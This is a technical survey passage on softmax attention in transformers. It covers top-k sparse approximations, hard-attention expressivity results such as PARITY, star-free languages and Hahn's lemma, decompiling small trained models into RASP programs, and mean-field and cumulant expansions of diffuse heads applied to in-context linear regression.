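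The values also affect which tokens are best to keep. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, constructs a row with weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and values 4, −2, 1 and 2.7, which gives an output of 2.15. Deleting one token at a time and measuring the change in the model's prediction ranks tokens 4 and 1 as the most important. But keeping those two gives 3.07, while keeping tokens 3 and 4 gives 2.21. Both choices discard a weight of 0.3, but keeping tokens 3 and 4 changes the output less because the weighted average of the discarded values (2.0) is close to that of the kept ones (2.21). When tokens 4 and 1 are kept, those averages are 0 and 3.07.

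Ranking tokens by attention weight seems to work well in practice, even though it ignores the values. In *Trust the Mass*, Shi and Gu (2026) looked for better sets of 4 to 32 tokens to keep in 220,656 attention rows from eight models. Finding the best set is NP-complete, so they searched exhaustively within a limited pool of candidates. The best sets they found had a median of only 2% to 5% less error than the sets with the highest weights. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from keeping so few tokens rather than from choosing the wrong ones.

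### Replacing softmax in trained models

Early experiments tried the most drastic replacement, a single token per head. *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) took a trained English-to-German translation model and replaced softmax with a maximum in its decoder, the part that writes the translation. The model could still translate, but with a significant loss of quality. Its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, fell by 1.21 points from 27.55.

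Training the decoder with hard attention from the start removed the drop and gave a score of 27.73. Also using hard attention in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, reduced the score to 26.60. Xu and colleagues suggest that encoder heads may need to attend to more tokens, though they also think hard attention may make the encoder harder to train. *AxFormer* (2020) also reports lower accuracy when hard attention replaces softmax in every layer, especially the deeper ones. Its method replaces softmax one layer at a time and keeps each change only if the loss on held-out data falls.

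These translation models worked on single sentences. For language models reading documents of 4,096 tokens, Shi and Gu report a median discarded weight of 0.38 when each head keeps 4 tokens, 0.28 with 8, 0.13 with 32 and 0.04 with 128. Keeping the top 8 raised the models' prediction loss by 0.11 to 0.33 nats, which means the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell by 10% to 28%. *Kascade* (2025) reports that the top 256 tokens hold 95% of the weight in almost all heads outside the first layer, where attention is much flatter.

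Benchmark scores can hold up with even fewer tokens. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* tested a version of Llama-3-8B on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks scored out of 100. The model processed each text with full attention. When it generated its answer, each head attended only to its top $k$ tokens from the text and all the tokens generated so far.

| Tokens of the text kept per head | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
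|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| 32 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 65.9 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| All | 90.3 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

With a text of 32,768 tokens, keeping 32 per head (0.1%) matched full attention. At 131,072 tokens, the score fell to 58.5 with 8,192 tokens kept and recovered to 73.4 with 16,384. These erratic results are weak evidence about how many tokens the model needs at that length.

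Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges*, also found that Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B models could match full attention while keeping only a small share of the text. They then fixed the number of kept tokens at 2,048 and replaced some of the true top tokens with others. Scores improved as the share of true top tokens rose, then levelled off. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which selects tokens with an approximate method that takes less compute, performed well on the same benchmark although only about 60% of its selections were true top tokens.

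A benchmark score can stay the same while the model's predictions change, so Mirzanejad measured the change in predictions directly, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Mirzanejad used texts of 2,048 tokens and kept only the top 128 in every head of the last three full-attention layers. The average divergence from the unmodified model was 0.0011 for SmolLM2, 0.0007 for Gemma and 0.0012 for Qwen. Keeping the 128 most recent tokens instead gave 0.18, 0.04 and 0.26, so the small error depends on choosing the right tokens. The top-128 models also produced the same 24-token continuation as the originals in 86 of 90 cases, although 19 of SmolLM2's 30 continuations were empty.

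How many tokens a model needs also depends heavily on the task. To reach 95% of its normal performance in the RULER experiments, a model needed 0.001% of the text (about one token in 100,000) to find a single planted sentence, 0.23% to answer questions, and 8.87% to count words. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are variants of finding planted text, so its average score favours sharp approximations. Approximating a head that helps the model count will probably require keeping thousands of tokens from a long text.

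## What theorems about hard attention say about softmax models

Many theorems about transformers apply to models with hard attention, so theorists need to know when a whole softmax model can match a hard-attention model. The theorems are usually about formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all strings of balanced brackets. A model recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string, however long.

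### Why theorists chose hard attention

Under unique-hard attention, a token's new vector depends on only two old vectors, its own and that of the token it attends to, so the number of possible vectors stays small. For strings of 1,000 bits, there are 2,000 possible starting vectors (two symbols at 1,000 positions), so a layer with one head can produce at most 4 million (2,000²) different vectors. A softmax average can depend on all 1,000 bits at once, and there are about $10^{301}$ such strings.

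Lin and Barcelo use this count to explain why unique-hard transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by Boolean circuits of fixed depth whose size grows polynomially with the length of the input. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ excludes some simple counting problems, so unique-hard transformers can't solve those problems either.

Hahn (2019) adds an empirical reason in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Studies of trained transformers had found that attention often concentrates on one or a few tokens, especially in the most important heads. The measurements above show this concentration in some heads but not others.

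### What hard-attention models recognise

A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading the string once from left to right. A regular language is star-free if one can define it from single symbols using only union, concatenation and complement (all strings not in a given language), without an operator for unlimited repetition. Repetitions of *ab*, such as *ababab*, form a star-free language because they are the strings that don't start with *b*, don't end with *a*, and never contain *aa* or *bb*. Repetitions of *aa*, such as *aaaa*, form a regular language that is not star-free.

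*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that unique-hard transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages if each token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself, and the model has no other information about position.

A two-layer model can recognise repetitions of *ab* as follows. In the first layer, all scores are equal and ties go to the rightmost position, so each token attends to the one just before it. A feed-forward block then marks an error wherever two neighbouring symbols are the same or the string starts with *b*. In the second layer, error marks get the top score, so the last token attends to an earlier error if there is one. The model accepts if there is no error and the last symbol is *b*.

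The languages a model recognises depend on both assumptions, that a token can't attend to itself and that there are no position embeddings. If a token can also attend to itself, as in GPT-style models, a masked hard-attention model without position embeddings can't distinguish *ab* from *aab*. It recognises only the star-free languages in which repeating a symbol immediately after itself doesn't change whether a string belongs to the language. Adding suitable sine-wave position embeddings instead expands what the model recognises to every regular language in AC⁰, including the language of repetitions of *aa*.

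No choice of position embeddings lets a unique-hard transformer recognise PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. Hahn proved that for any such transformer, one can fix a tenth of the bits of a long string so that the output depends on only a constant number of the others. The fixed bits get the top scores, so the heads attend to them and ignore nearly all the other bits. Flipping an ignored bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model misclassifies one of the two strings.

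Average-hard models can count, so they can determine whether *a*'s outnumber *b*'s. With position embeddings, they can also recognise PARITY. One head computes the fraction of 1s, $k/n$, and another attends to position $k$ and retrieves whether $k$ is odd or even.

| Language | Example | Unique-hard, strict masking only | Unique-hard, any position embeddings | Average-hard, with position embeddings |
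|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of *ab* | *ababab* | yes | yes | yes |
| Repetitions of *aa* | *aaaa* | no | yes | yes |
| Some *a*'s, then equally many *b*'s | *aabb* | no | yes | yes |
| Balanced brackets | (()()) | no | no | yes |
| More *a*'s than *b*'s | *aabab* | no | no | yes |
| PARITY | 10110 | no | no | yes |

Average-hard models are limited too, to languages in TC⁰, the class obtained by adding majority gates to the circuits of AC⁰. Lin and Barcelo note that nobody has exactly characterised the languages that average-hard models with position embeddings recognise.

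These limits apply to models that answer as soon as they have read the string. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved that a transformer that can write any number of intermediate tokens before answering is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. According to Yang and colleagues, this proof introduced average-hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proved the same result for softmax attention, in a model that multiplies its attention scores by $\log n$ and has an exact step function in its feed-forward blocks.

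### Hahn's lemma

Changing one symbol can move all of a hard-attention head's weight to a different token. Hahn proved that softmax models become less and less sensitive to single symbols as the text grows. Yang and colleagues list four conditions for this result:

- The model uses ordinary softmax attention.
- The number and values of its parameters don't depend on the length $n$.
- Its position embeddings stay within a fixed range.
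- Its feed-forward and normalisation steps are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that a small change in their input causes at most a proportional change in their output.

Changing one symbol, other than the one where the model gives its answer, then changes the output by $O(1/n)$, where $n$ is the length of the text. In an average-hard model, the change can stay the same size however long the text is.

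Under these conditions, the proof bounds every score between $-A$ and $A$ for some $A$ that doesn't depend on $n$, so no token's weight can exceed $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. The changed token's own vector may change a lot, but it makes up only about $1/n$ of any other token's average. In the next layer, it again contributes about $1/n$, and the other vectors have each changed by about $1/n$, so their average has too. The attention weights also shift slightly, which Hahn's written proof leaves out, but this adds only another term of order $1/n$. Each further layer increases the constant, but the total change is still of order $1/n$.

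The lemma is therefore a result about diffuse attention, since bounded scores make every row diffuse once the text is long enough. The required length can be very large. With scores between −5 and 5, one token can score 10 points above all the others, a lead that gave it nearly all the weight among 1,000 tokens in the earlier example. The constant also grows exponentially with depth. For $A = 5$ and two layers, it is more than $10^{18}$ times the change in the symbol's embedding, so the proved bound is uninformative for texts of any practical length. Hahn makes the related point that for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that recognises PARITY perfectly up to that length.

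### PARITY with a shrinking margin

PARITY shows the difference between hard and soft attention clearly, because changing any bit changes the answer. In the lookup described above, suppose there is a start token at position 0 and the position embeddings contain $j/n$, its square, and a value of 1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. The score $2(k/n)(j/n) - (j/n)^2$ is highest at $j = k$, so an average-hard head returns exactly 1 if $k$ is even and −1 if $k$ is odd. But because no two of these scores differ by more than 1, a softmax head spreads its weight over the whole string, the 1s and −1s nearly cancel, and the output is within $3/n$ of zero in both cases.

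Hahn's lemma still allows a softmax model to classify every string correctly. It only requires the outputs for neighbouring strings to get closer together as $n$ grows, so that the model's probability for the right answer approaches ½. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a model that behaves this way. It has two layers:

1. A uniform head in the first layer computes $k/n$, the number of 1s divided by the number of tokens. It also computes $1/n$.
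2. A feed-forward block compares $k/n$ with each token's position. It writes $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Both average the marks from step 2, and the model subtracts the second average from the first.

For even $n$, the result is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the second-layer heads favour their positions. The result is positive when $k$ is odd and negative when $k$ is even. With $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, $s$ is 0.00015 in size, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.50004. With $n = 1{,}000$, that probability is 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it classified all of them correctly.

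All the working heads in this model are diffuse. With $c = 1$, the participation number of the second-layer heads is about $0.63n$. Yet a diffuse approximation would be of little use, because the answer depends on the sign of a very small number. At $n = 100$, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of $s$ is too large to distinguish odd from even. An approximation of a head's output guarantees the right answer only if its error is smaller than the margin.

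Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, can restore the margin. In its original form, it scales up even a tiny $s$ to a fixed size. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Chiang and Cholak's margin still shrinks on long strings.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* warns that being able to represent a language doesn't generally imply being able to learn it. For example, Chiang and Cholak couldn't train a transformer to recognise PARITY with any of the settings they tried. The loss of their hand-built model oscillates rapidly as the parameter that computes $k/n$ varies, so gradient descent would be unlikely to find the right value.

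Yang, Chiang and Angluin argue that unique-hard models are in some sense more realistic than softmax models that can compute PARITY, since trained transformers don't learn PARITY and unique-hard models can't compute it. But this argument works only for some languages. Transformers readily learn to tell whether *a*'s outnumber *b*'s, which unique-hard models can't compute either.

### Four ways round the lemma

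The ways round Hahn's lemma that Yang and colleagues know of each drop one of its conditions.

| Change to the model | Condition dropped | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores by a factor that grows with $n$ | Ordinary softmax | Standard heads have a fixed temperature |
| Round intermediate results | Fixed parameters | Feed-forward blocks or embeddings have to grow with $n$ |
| Use layer normalisation in its original form | Lipschitz continuity | Practical versions add a constant that removes the effect |
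| Let position embeddings grow with position | Bounded position embeddings | Vectors grow without limit |

These changes matter most when one layer's result feeds another. If a layer's outputs for "true" and "false" differ by only $1/n$, a later layer that requires a fixed difference between them won't work.

Yang and colleagues show that softmax transformers can recognise every star-free language if either the inverse temperature or the position embeddings grow in proportion to the input length $n$. A single set of parameters then works at every length. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a newer construction of this kind for PARITY, by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, that uses growing position encodings and no layer normalisation.

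### Counting results for softmax itself

Some theorems apply directly to softmax attention. They build on RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021, with operations that mirror those of a transformer. RASP programs compile into average-hard transformers, so they don't show what softmax can do. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) therefore defines a restricted version, C-RASP, whose programs each compile exactly into a softmax transformer that works on strings of any length.

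A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far have some property. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine true and false values. To recognise balanced brackets, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and records a violation wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. It accepts if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. The string "())(" has equal counts, but the program rejects it because of a violation at the third symbol.

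The same program is a one-line formula in temporal counting logic, which Yang and Chiang proved equivalent to C-RASP:

$$\#[\,\text{opening}\,] = \#[\,\text{closing}\,] \;\wedge\; \#\big[\,\#[\,\text{closing}\,] > \#[\,\text{opening}\,]\,\big] = 0.$$

Here $\#[\ldots]$ is the number of positions so far where the statement in brackets is true. C-RASP can also recognise strings like *aabbcc*, with equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in that order, but it cannot recognise PARITY.

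The translation into softmax is exact because it uses only uniform attention. A uniform head returns counts divided by the number of tokens, $n$, which doesn't change which of two counts is larger. But the results may differ by as little as $1/n$, so the construction enlarges the difference with layer normalisation, the third method in the table above.

### Can softmax and average-hard attention imitate each other?

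In 2024, Yang and Chiang wrote that nobody knew whether softmax attention could simulate average-hard attention, or the reverse. This question has now been partly answered. As the last section explained, softmax can imitate any average-hard model if its inverse temperature may grow enough with the length of the text. When the gap between the highest and next-highest scores stays large enough, *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* does this by scaling the queries only in proportion to $\log n$. Under the conditions of Hahn's lemma, however, no softmax model can reproduce an output that changes by a fixed amount when one symbol changes.

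Softmax can give tokens unequal, nonzero weights, which a single average-hard attention head can't do. With fixed-precision numbers, this doesn't let softmax transformers recognise anything new. Suppose each *a* gets three times the weight of each *b*. The *a*'s then have more than half the weight exactly when three times their number exceeds the number of *b*'s, which a counting program can check directly. Yang and Chiang proved that C-RASP, a language for such programs, can express every fixed-precision softmax transformer of the kind they study. Average-hard transformers can run every C-RASP program, so they can simulate these softmax transformers too.

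How far theorems about hard attention apply to softmax transformers is still an open question. Lin and Barcelo wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether softmax transformers recognise every language that unique-hard transformers do, and that their relationship to average-hard transformers was not fully settled. They suggest average-hard transformers in which every head is uniform as a promising approximation to softmax transformers. So far, the results that transfer most directly to softmax are about diffuse attention, although theorists adopted hard attention partly because trained heads looked sharp.

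### Extracting programs from trained models

None of these theorems shows what a trained model does. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, investigated this by converting small trained transformers into programs. They trained GPT-2-style models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

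The target language, D-RASP, keeps softmax. Its "select" operation computes attention scores, "aggregate" takes the softmax-weighted average, and other operations represent the feed-forward blocks and the output layer. Programs start from variables for each token's identity and position. The translation from transformer to program is exact if a linear map can replace every layer normalisation.

The exact program is usually too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the program for a one-layer model had 56 lines and the program for a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts that have little effect on the output, and replace learned matrices with simple operations where they can, such as "attend to the same token". This reduced both programs to equivalent three-line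 versions.

A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, it has to give the same prediction at every position that counted in training. The table shows the results for the model that generalised best on each task, where generalising means at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Best model on each task | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
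|---|---|---|
| Generalised, decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Generalised, not decompiled | 0 | 5 |
| Did not generalise, not decompiled | 3 | 3 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks were finding the most frequent symbol, two versions of majority, sorting, counting from one number to another, and three kinds of copying in which every symbol or pair of symbols is unique. The three failures were PARITY, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The best PARITY model was right 94% of the time on short inputs but only 63% on the longest ones, where guessing would give about 50%.

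Some of the extracted programs closely resemble those in the theory. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program computes the proportions of opening and closing brackets by uniform averaging and compares them, much as a C-RASP program would. To copy a string without repeated symbols, the program uses sharp attention. One step reads the previous token, and the next finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it.

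The sorting program depends on the difference between sharp and diffuse attention. Each token attends most to the smallest number larger than itself, and a feed-forward operation converts the resulting average into a choice of next number. The largest number has no larger number to attend to, so its attention is diffuse, and the same operation maps the resulting average to the end-of-sequence token. If this head attended only to its top token, the program would still work for every number except the last, where the model would lose its signal to stop.

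Huang and colleagues interpret their results as direct evidence that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often implement simple programs, but the link is imperfect. When they retrained models with ten random seeds per task, all ten models trained to copy strings with unique pairs generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. On one of the majority tasks, two models could be decompiled although none generalised.

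Part of the link also comes from the test. Programs had to match the models on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths where a model that doesn't generalise may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and repeated the test on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The others were still too complex to decompile, even on the lengths where they worked.

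The five formal-language models that generalised but didn't decompile all failed when Huang and colleagues made layer normalisation linear. The third way round Hahn's lemma requires magnifying small differences while leaving large ones alone, which a linear map can't do. Those models may have relied on something similar, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

A successful program may not be the only good description of a model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites evidence that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several circuits. On the most-frequent-symbol task, the ten seeds produced seven different pruned networks but only one program, which makes it less likely that the program is an accident of pruning. The 90% threshold still allows a program to be wrong on up to one input in ten,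 and those could be the unusual inputs where a correct estimate matters most.

The experiments don't show that trained heads are close to hard attention, because D-RASP would represent a head with intermediate weights just as faithfully. They also used small models, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but they suggest that a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main evidence is that researchers have found heads in real language models that copy the same way as the program for copying strings without repeated symbols.

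## Replacing a diffuse head by an average over a distribution

A diffuse head attends to too many tokens to list, but its output can still be described briefly, because an average over thousands of tokens depends mainly on how common each kind of token is. If a probability distribution describes the tokens well, the average over that distribution should be close to the head's output on any particular text.

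### A ratio of two averages

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the attention formula by the number of tokens, $n$, turns each of them into an average:

$$o = \frac{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}\,v_j}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s}\,v]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s}]}.$$

The equality is exact for any text. On the right, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution that the tokens come from, with the query held fixed. If the tokens are independent draws from that distribution, the two sides converge as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers, as Boursier and Boyer (2026) note in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*. The right-hand side is the head's mean-field limit, in which a distribution replaces the list of tokens.

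A distribution specifies how often each token vector occurs, but not the order of the tokens. If the vectors carry no information about position, reordering the tokens doesn't change the average, so the order can be ignored. Otherwise, the distribution has to describe positions as well as content.

### Expanding in the scores

The ratio still contains exponentials. When the scores are close together, a series in $\beta$ removes them. Its coefficients are joint cumulants, which generalise the mean and the covariance. They are the derivatives of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{ts+uv}]$ at $t = u = 0$. Differentiating once in $u$ gives the head's output at inverse temperature $t$, and expanding the result in $t$ gives

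$$o = \mathbb{E}[v] + \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,s) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\kappa(v,s,s) + \frac{\beta^3}{6}\,\kappa(v,s,s,s) + \dots$$

The first term is the plain average of the values, which is what uniform attention computes. The covariance corrects it according to whether high-scoring tokens tend to have high values. With bars for averages, the next two cumulants are

$$\kappa(v,s,s) = \mathbb{E}[(v-\bar v)(s-\bar s)^2], \qquad \kappa(v,s,s,s) = \mathbb{E}[(v-\bar v)(s-\bar s)^3] - 3\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,s)\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

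The series also applies to the actual tokens of a text, with ordinary averages in place of $\mathbb{E}$. For the row with scores 3, 2, 1, 0 and values 10, 2, 4, 0, the mean value is 4, the covariance is 3.5, and the next two cumulants are 1 and −4.75.

| Inverse temperature | Mean only | With covariance | With third-order term | With fourth-order term | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.35 | 4.355 | 4.354 | 4.354 |
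| 1 | 4 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.21 | 7.26 |
| 5 | 4 | 21.5 | 34 | −65 | 9.95 |

At $\beta = 5$, adding terms makes the estimate worse, because the series for this row converges only when $\beta$ is below $\pi/2$ (about 1.57).

If we stop after the covariance term, the error is at most $\beta^2R^2W/8$ by Taylor's theorem, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and $W$ is the largest distance between two values. In the example, this bound is 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the true error is 0.004. At $\beta = 1$ the bound is 11, which is more than the whole range of the values.

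The small parameter for the expansion is therefore $\beta R$, not one over the participation number, because a row can have a large participation number and still have scores too far apart for the covariance term alone to be accurate.

The covariance term is closely related to linear attention, a design that takes less compute and weights each value by its score instead of by the score's exponential. In the version without a softmax denominator, the output is $\frac1n\sum_j s_jv_j$, which is linear in the query. This output equals the covariance whenever the average score or the average value is zero.

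### The exact formula for Gaussian tokens

The series ends after the covariance if the token vectors have a Gaussian (normal) distribution. A token's score and value are both linear functions of its vector, so they are jointly Gaussian. For jointly Gaussian quantities, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{ts+uv}]$ is a quadratic polynomial in $t$ and $u$, and all its third and higher derivatives are zero. The output for a query token $z$ is then

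$$o(z) = Vm + V\,\Gamma K^\top Q z.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the token vectors and $\Gamma$ is their covariance matrix. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, with the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ absorbed into $Q$ or $K$. Token scores increase in the direction $K^\top Qz$. Weighting a Gaussian by the exponential of this score shifts its mean by $\Gamma K^\top Qz$ and leaves its covariance unchanged. $V$ then maps the shifted mean to a value.

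Boursier and Boyer take this formula from *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (Castin, Ablin and colleagues, 2025). The output is linear in $z$, so Gaussian tokens produce Gaussian outputs, and the same formula can be useful again in a later layer.

The formula is exact at any inverse temperature, even one that would make a finite row sharp, because it assumes infinitely many tokens. Suppose the token vectors are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, with $V = 1$ and $K^\top Qz = 5$. The formula gives an output of 5. With only 10,000 tokens, the output would usually be less than 5, because it is a weighted average of the tokens and the largest is typically about 3.85.

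### How many tokens the average needs

The denominator shows where the finite-length error comes from. Suppose the scores are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta = 1$. Each exponential has mean $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and mean square $e^{2\sigma^2}$. The variance of the denominator, divided by the square of its mean, is therefore

$$\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{n}.$$

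The square root of this is the typical relative error. The table gives it for 10,000 tokens.

| Standard deviation of scores | Relative error of the denominator | Tokens expected to supply half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1,587 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 228 |
| 3 | 90% | 13 |

The last column explains the rapid growth. Half of the denominator's expected value comes from tokens scoring more than $\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean. When $\sigma = 3$, a text of 10,000 tokens has only about 13 such tokens, and their number and scores vary a lot from text to text.

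The participation number is about $ne^{-\sigma^2}$ in this model, and the fraction $e^{-\sigma^2}$ also appears in *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries* (2026). For $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 tokens, this gives about 3,700, as in the earlier example with normal scores. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves the approximation for $\sigma$ well below $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is 4.3 for 10,000 tokens.

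These figures are for one fixed query. A longer query vector spreads the scores more widely, so an average over many queries includes some for which the text is much too short. Boursier and Boyer bound this average for token vectors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If $\tau \ge 1$ measures the spread of the token vectors, the mean squared error of the output is at most

$$c_1\,\tau^6\,\frac{\ln n}{n^{\,c_2/\tau^2}},$$

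where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the head's matrices. The proof uses the law of large numbers when no exponential is too large. Otherwise, it uses the fact that the output can't be longer than the longest value vector.

Spread affects both the exponent of $n$ and the constant in front. Suppose that, ignoring the logarithm, four times as many tokens are enough to halve the squared-error bound. If $\tau$ doubles, the exponent falls to a quarter of its value, and halving the bound requires 256 times as many tokens.

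Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, prove two kinds of bound. For all queries up to a given length, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, but with a constant that grows exponentially in the square of that length. Their other bound avoids this constant by considering averages over all the head's outputs, such as their mean. The error of such an average falls as $n^{-r}$, up to logarithmic factors, with

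$$r = \frac{1}{2(1+32H^2)}, \qquad H = \|\Sigma^{1/2}K^\top Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}\|.$$

$\Sigma$ describes the spread of the tokens and equals $\Gamma$ if they are Gaussian. Bohbot and colleagues call $H$ the attention horizon. It is the largest score that two tokens can have if each is at most one standard deviation from the mean. For Gaussian tokens, they derive the better exponent $1/(2(1+H^2))$, which closely matched their simulations in four dimensions.

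| Attention horizon $H$ | General exponent | Extra tokens to halve the error | Gaussian exponent | Extra tokens to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 260,000 times | 0.4 | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 0.015 | $7\times10^{19}$ times | 0.25 | 16 times |

Boursier and Boyer describe these rates as sharper than their own, but note that the rates apply to averages over outputs, whereas their bound also covers the gradients used in training. Neither general bound is a practical guarantee for a head with widely spread scores. At $H = 1$, the general exponent gives almost no improvement at any realistic length.

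### Trained heads that act like linear attention

In-context linear regression, a task that researchers use to study how transformers learn from examples in a prompt, satisfies the assumptions by design. Each prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise, and the hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict $y$ for a new $x$. The $x_i$ are independent and Gaussian, and their order doesn't matter.

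He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models on prompts with 40 pairs and five-dimensional $x$. In the two-head model, one head's scores were about $0.13\,x_i\cdot x$ and the other's were about $-0.13\,x_i\cdot x$. The model subtracted the second head's output from the first and multiplied the difference by about 3.5.

This works because changing the sign of every score changes the sign of the covariance term in the cumulant series but leaves the mean and the third-order term unchanged. Subtracting one head from the other therefore cancels those two terms and doubles the covariance term. The scores are small, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for a typical $x$, so the later terms matter little. The prediction is about 0.89 times the covariance between $y_i$ and $x_i\cdot x$ over the 40 pairs.

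He and colleagues identify this as one step of gradient descent on the examples, with the mean of the $x_i$ subtracted. In their tests, the prediction errors of this step nearly matched those of the trained model. They also prove that the two predictions differ by at most order $\gamma d$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for noise, where $\gamma$ is the score multiplier (0.13 here) and $d$ is the dimension of $x$. In the experiment, $\gamma d$ is 0.65, which is not small, so the measured agreement is better evidence for the approximation than the bound is.

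A model with one head can't cancel the mean in this way, and it learned a larger multiplier of 0.52. Chen and colleagues show that small scores don't suit a single head because its output then has to be multiplied by more, which amplifies noise. Large scores also increase noise because they put the weight on fewer examples. With a score variance of $B$, the noise is proportional to $e^B/B$, which is smallest at $B = 1$. The best single head therefore has a noise term $e$ times as large as $d/n$ alone would give. It acts as a kernel smoother, averaging the $y_i$ with more weight on examples similar to $x$.

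Chen and colleagues derive linear attention from this head when the prompt is much longer than the dimension. The weighted average of the $x_i$ is then close to its expected value, which has a squared length of about 1. The squared error around it is about $ed/n$. With $d = 64$, this is 0.17 for $n = 1{,}000$ examples but 2.7 for $n = 64$, which is larger than the squared length of the expected value. They state that the approximation is not valid when $d/n$ stays constant as $d$ and $n$ grow.

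Replacing the sample by its distribution requires many more examples than dimensions. The two-head model avoids this step by computing a covariance over the actual examples, so it requires only that the scores be small.

Boursier and Boyer extend the comparison to training. They prove that a softmax head trained on this task gets within any chosen margin of the best possible error if the prompts are long enough and the starting point is suitable. The theorem doesn't give the required prompt length. In their experiments, also with five-dimensional $x$, linear attention made smaller errors than single-head softmax at every length, and the difference narrowed as prompts got longer.

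Softmax attention handled changes in prompt length better than linear attention. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on prompts of 40 examples were tested on prompts of up to 100. The softmax models kept improving, while the linear models' errors began to rise beyond 40. Softmax divides by a sum over the tokens present, but the linear model had learned weights suited to a fixed length.

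### What changes with real text

Dependence between the tokens of real text can make these errors much larger. If 10,000 tokens fall into groups of 100, and the scores within each group are identical, there are only 100 independent scores. For $\sigma = 1$, the denominator's relative error is then 13% instead of 1.3%. *Bulk-edge sticking beyond the Perron mode in Gaussian softmax attention* (2026) gives an exact formula for the covariance between the exponentials of tokens $j$ and $k$ when queries are random Gaussian and keys are fixed. Apart from a factor for the length of each key, the covariance is $e^{\beta^2k_j\cdot k_k/p}-1$, where $p$ is the number of entries in a key. This is positive whenever the two keys point in similar directions, so the fluctuations of the exponentials don't average out as independent ones would.

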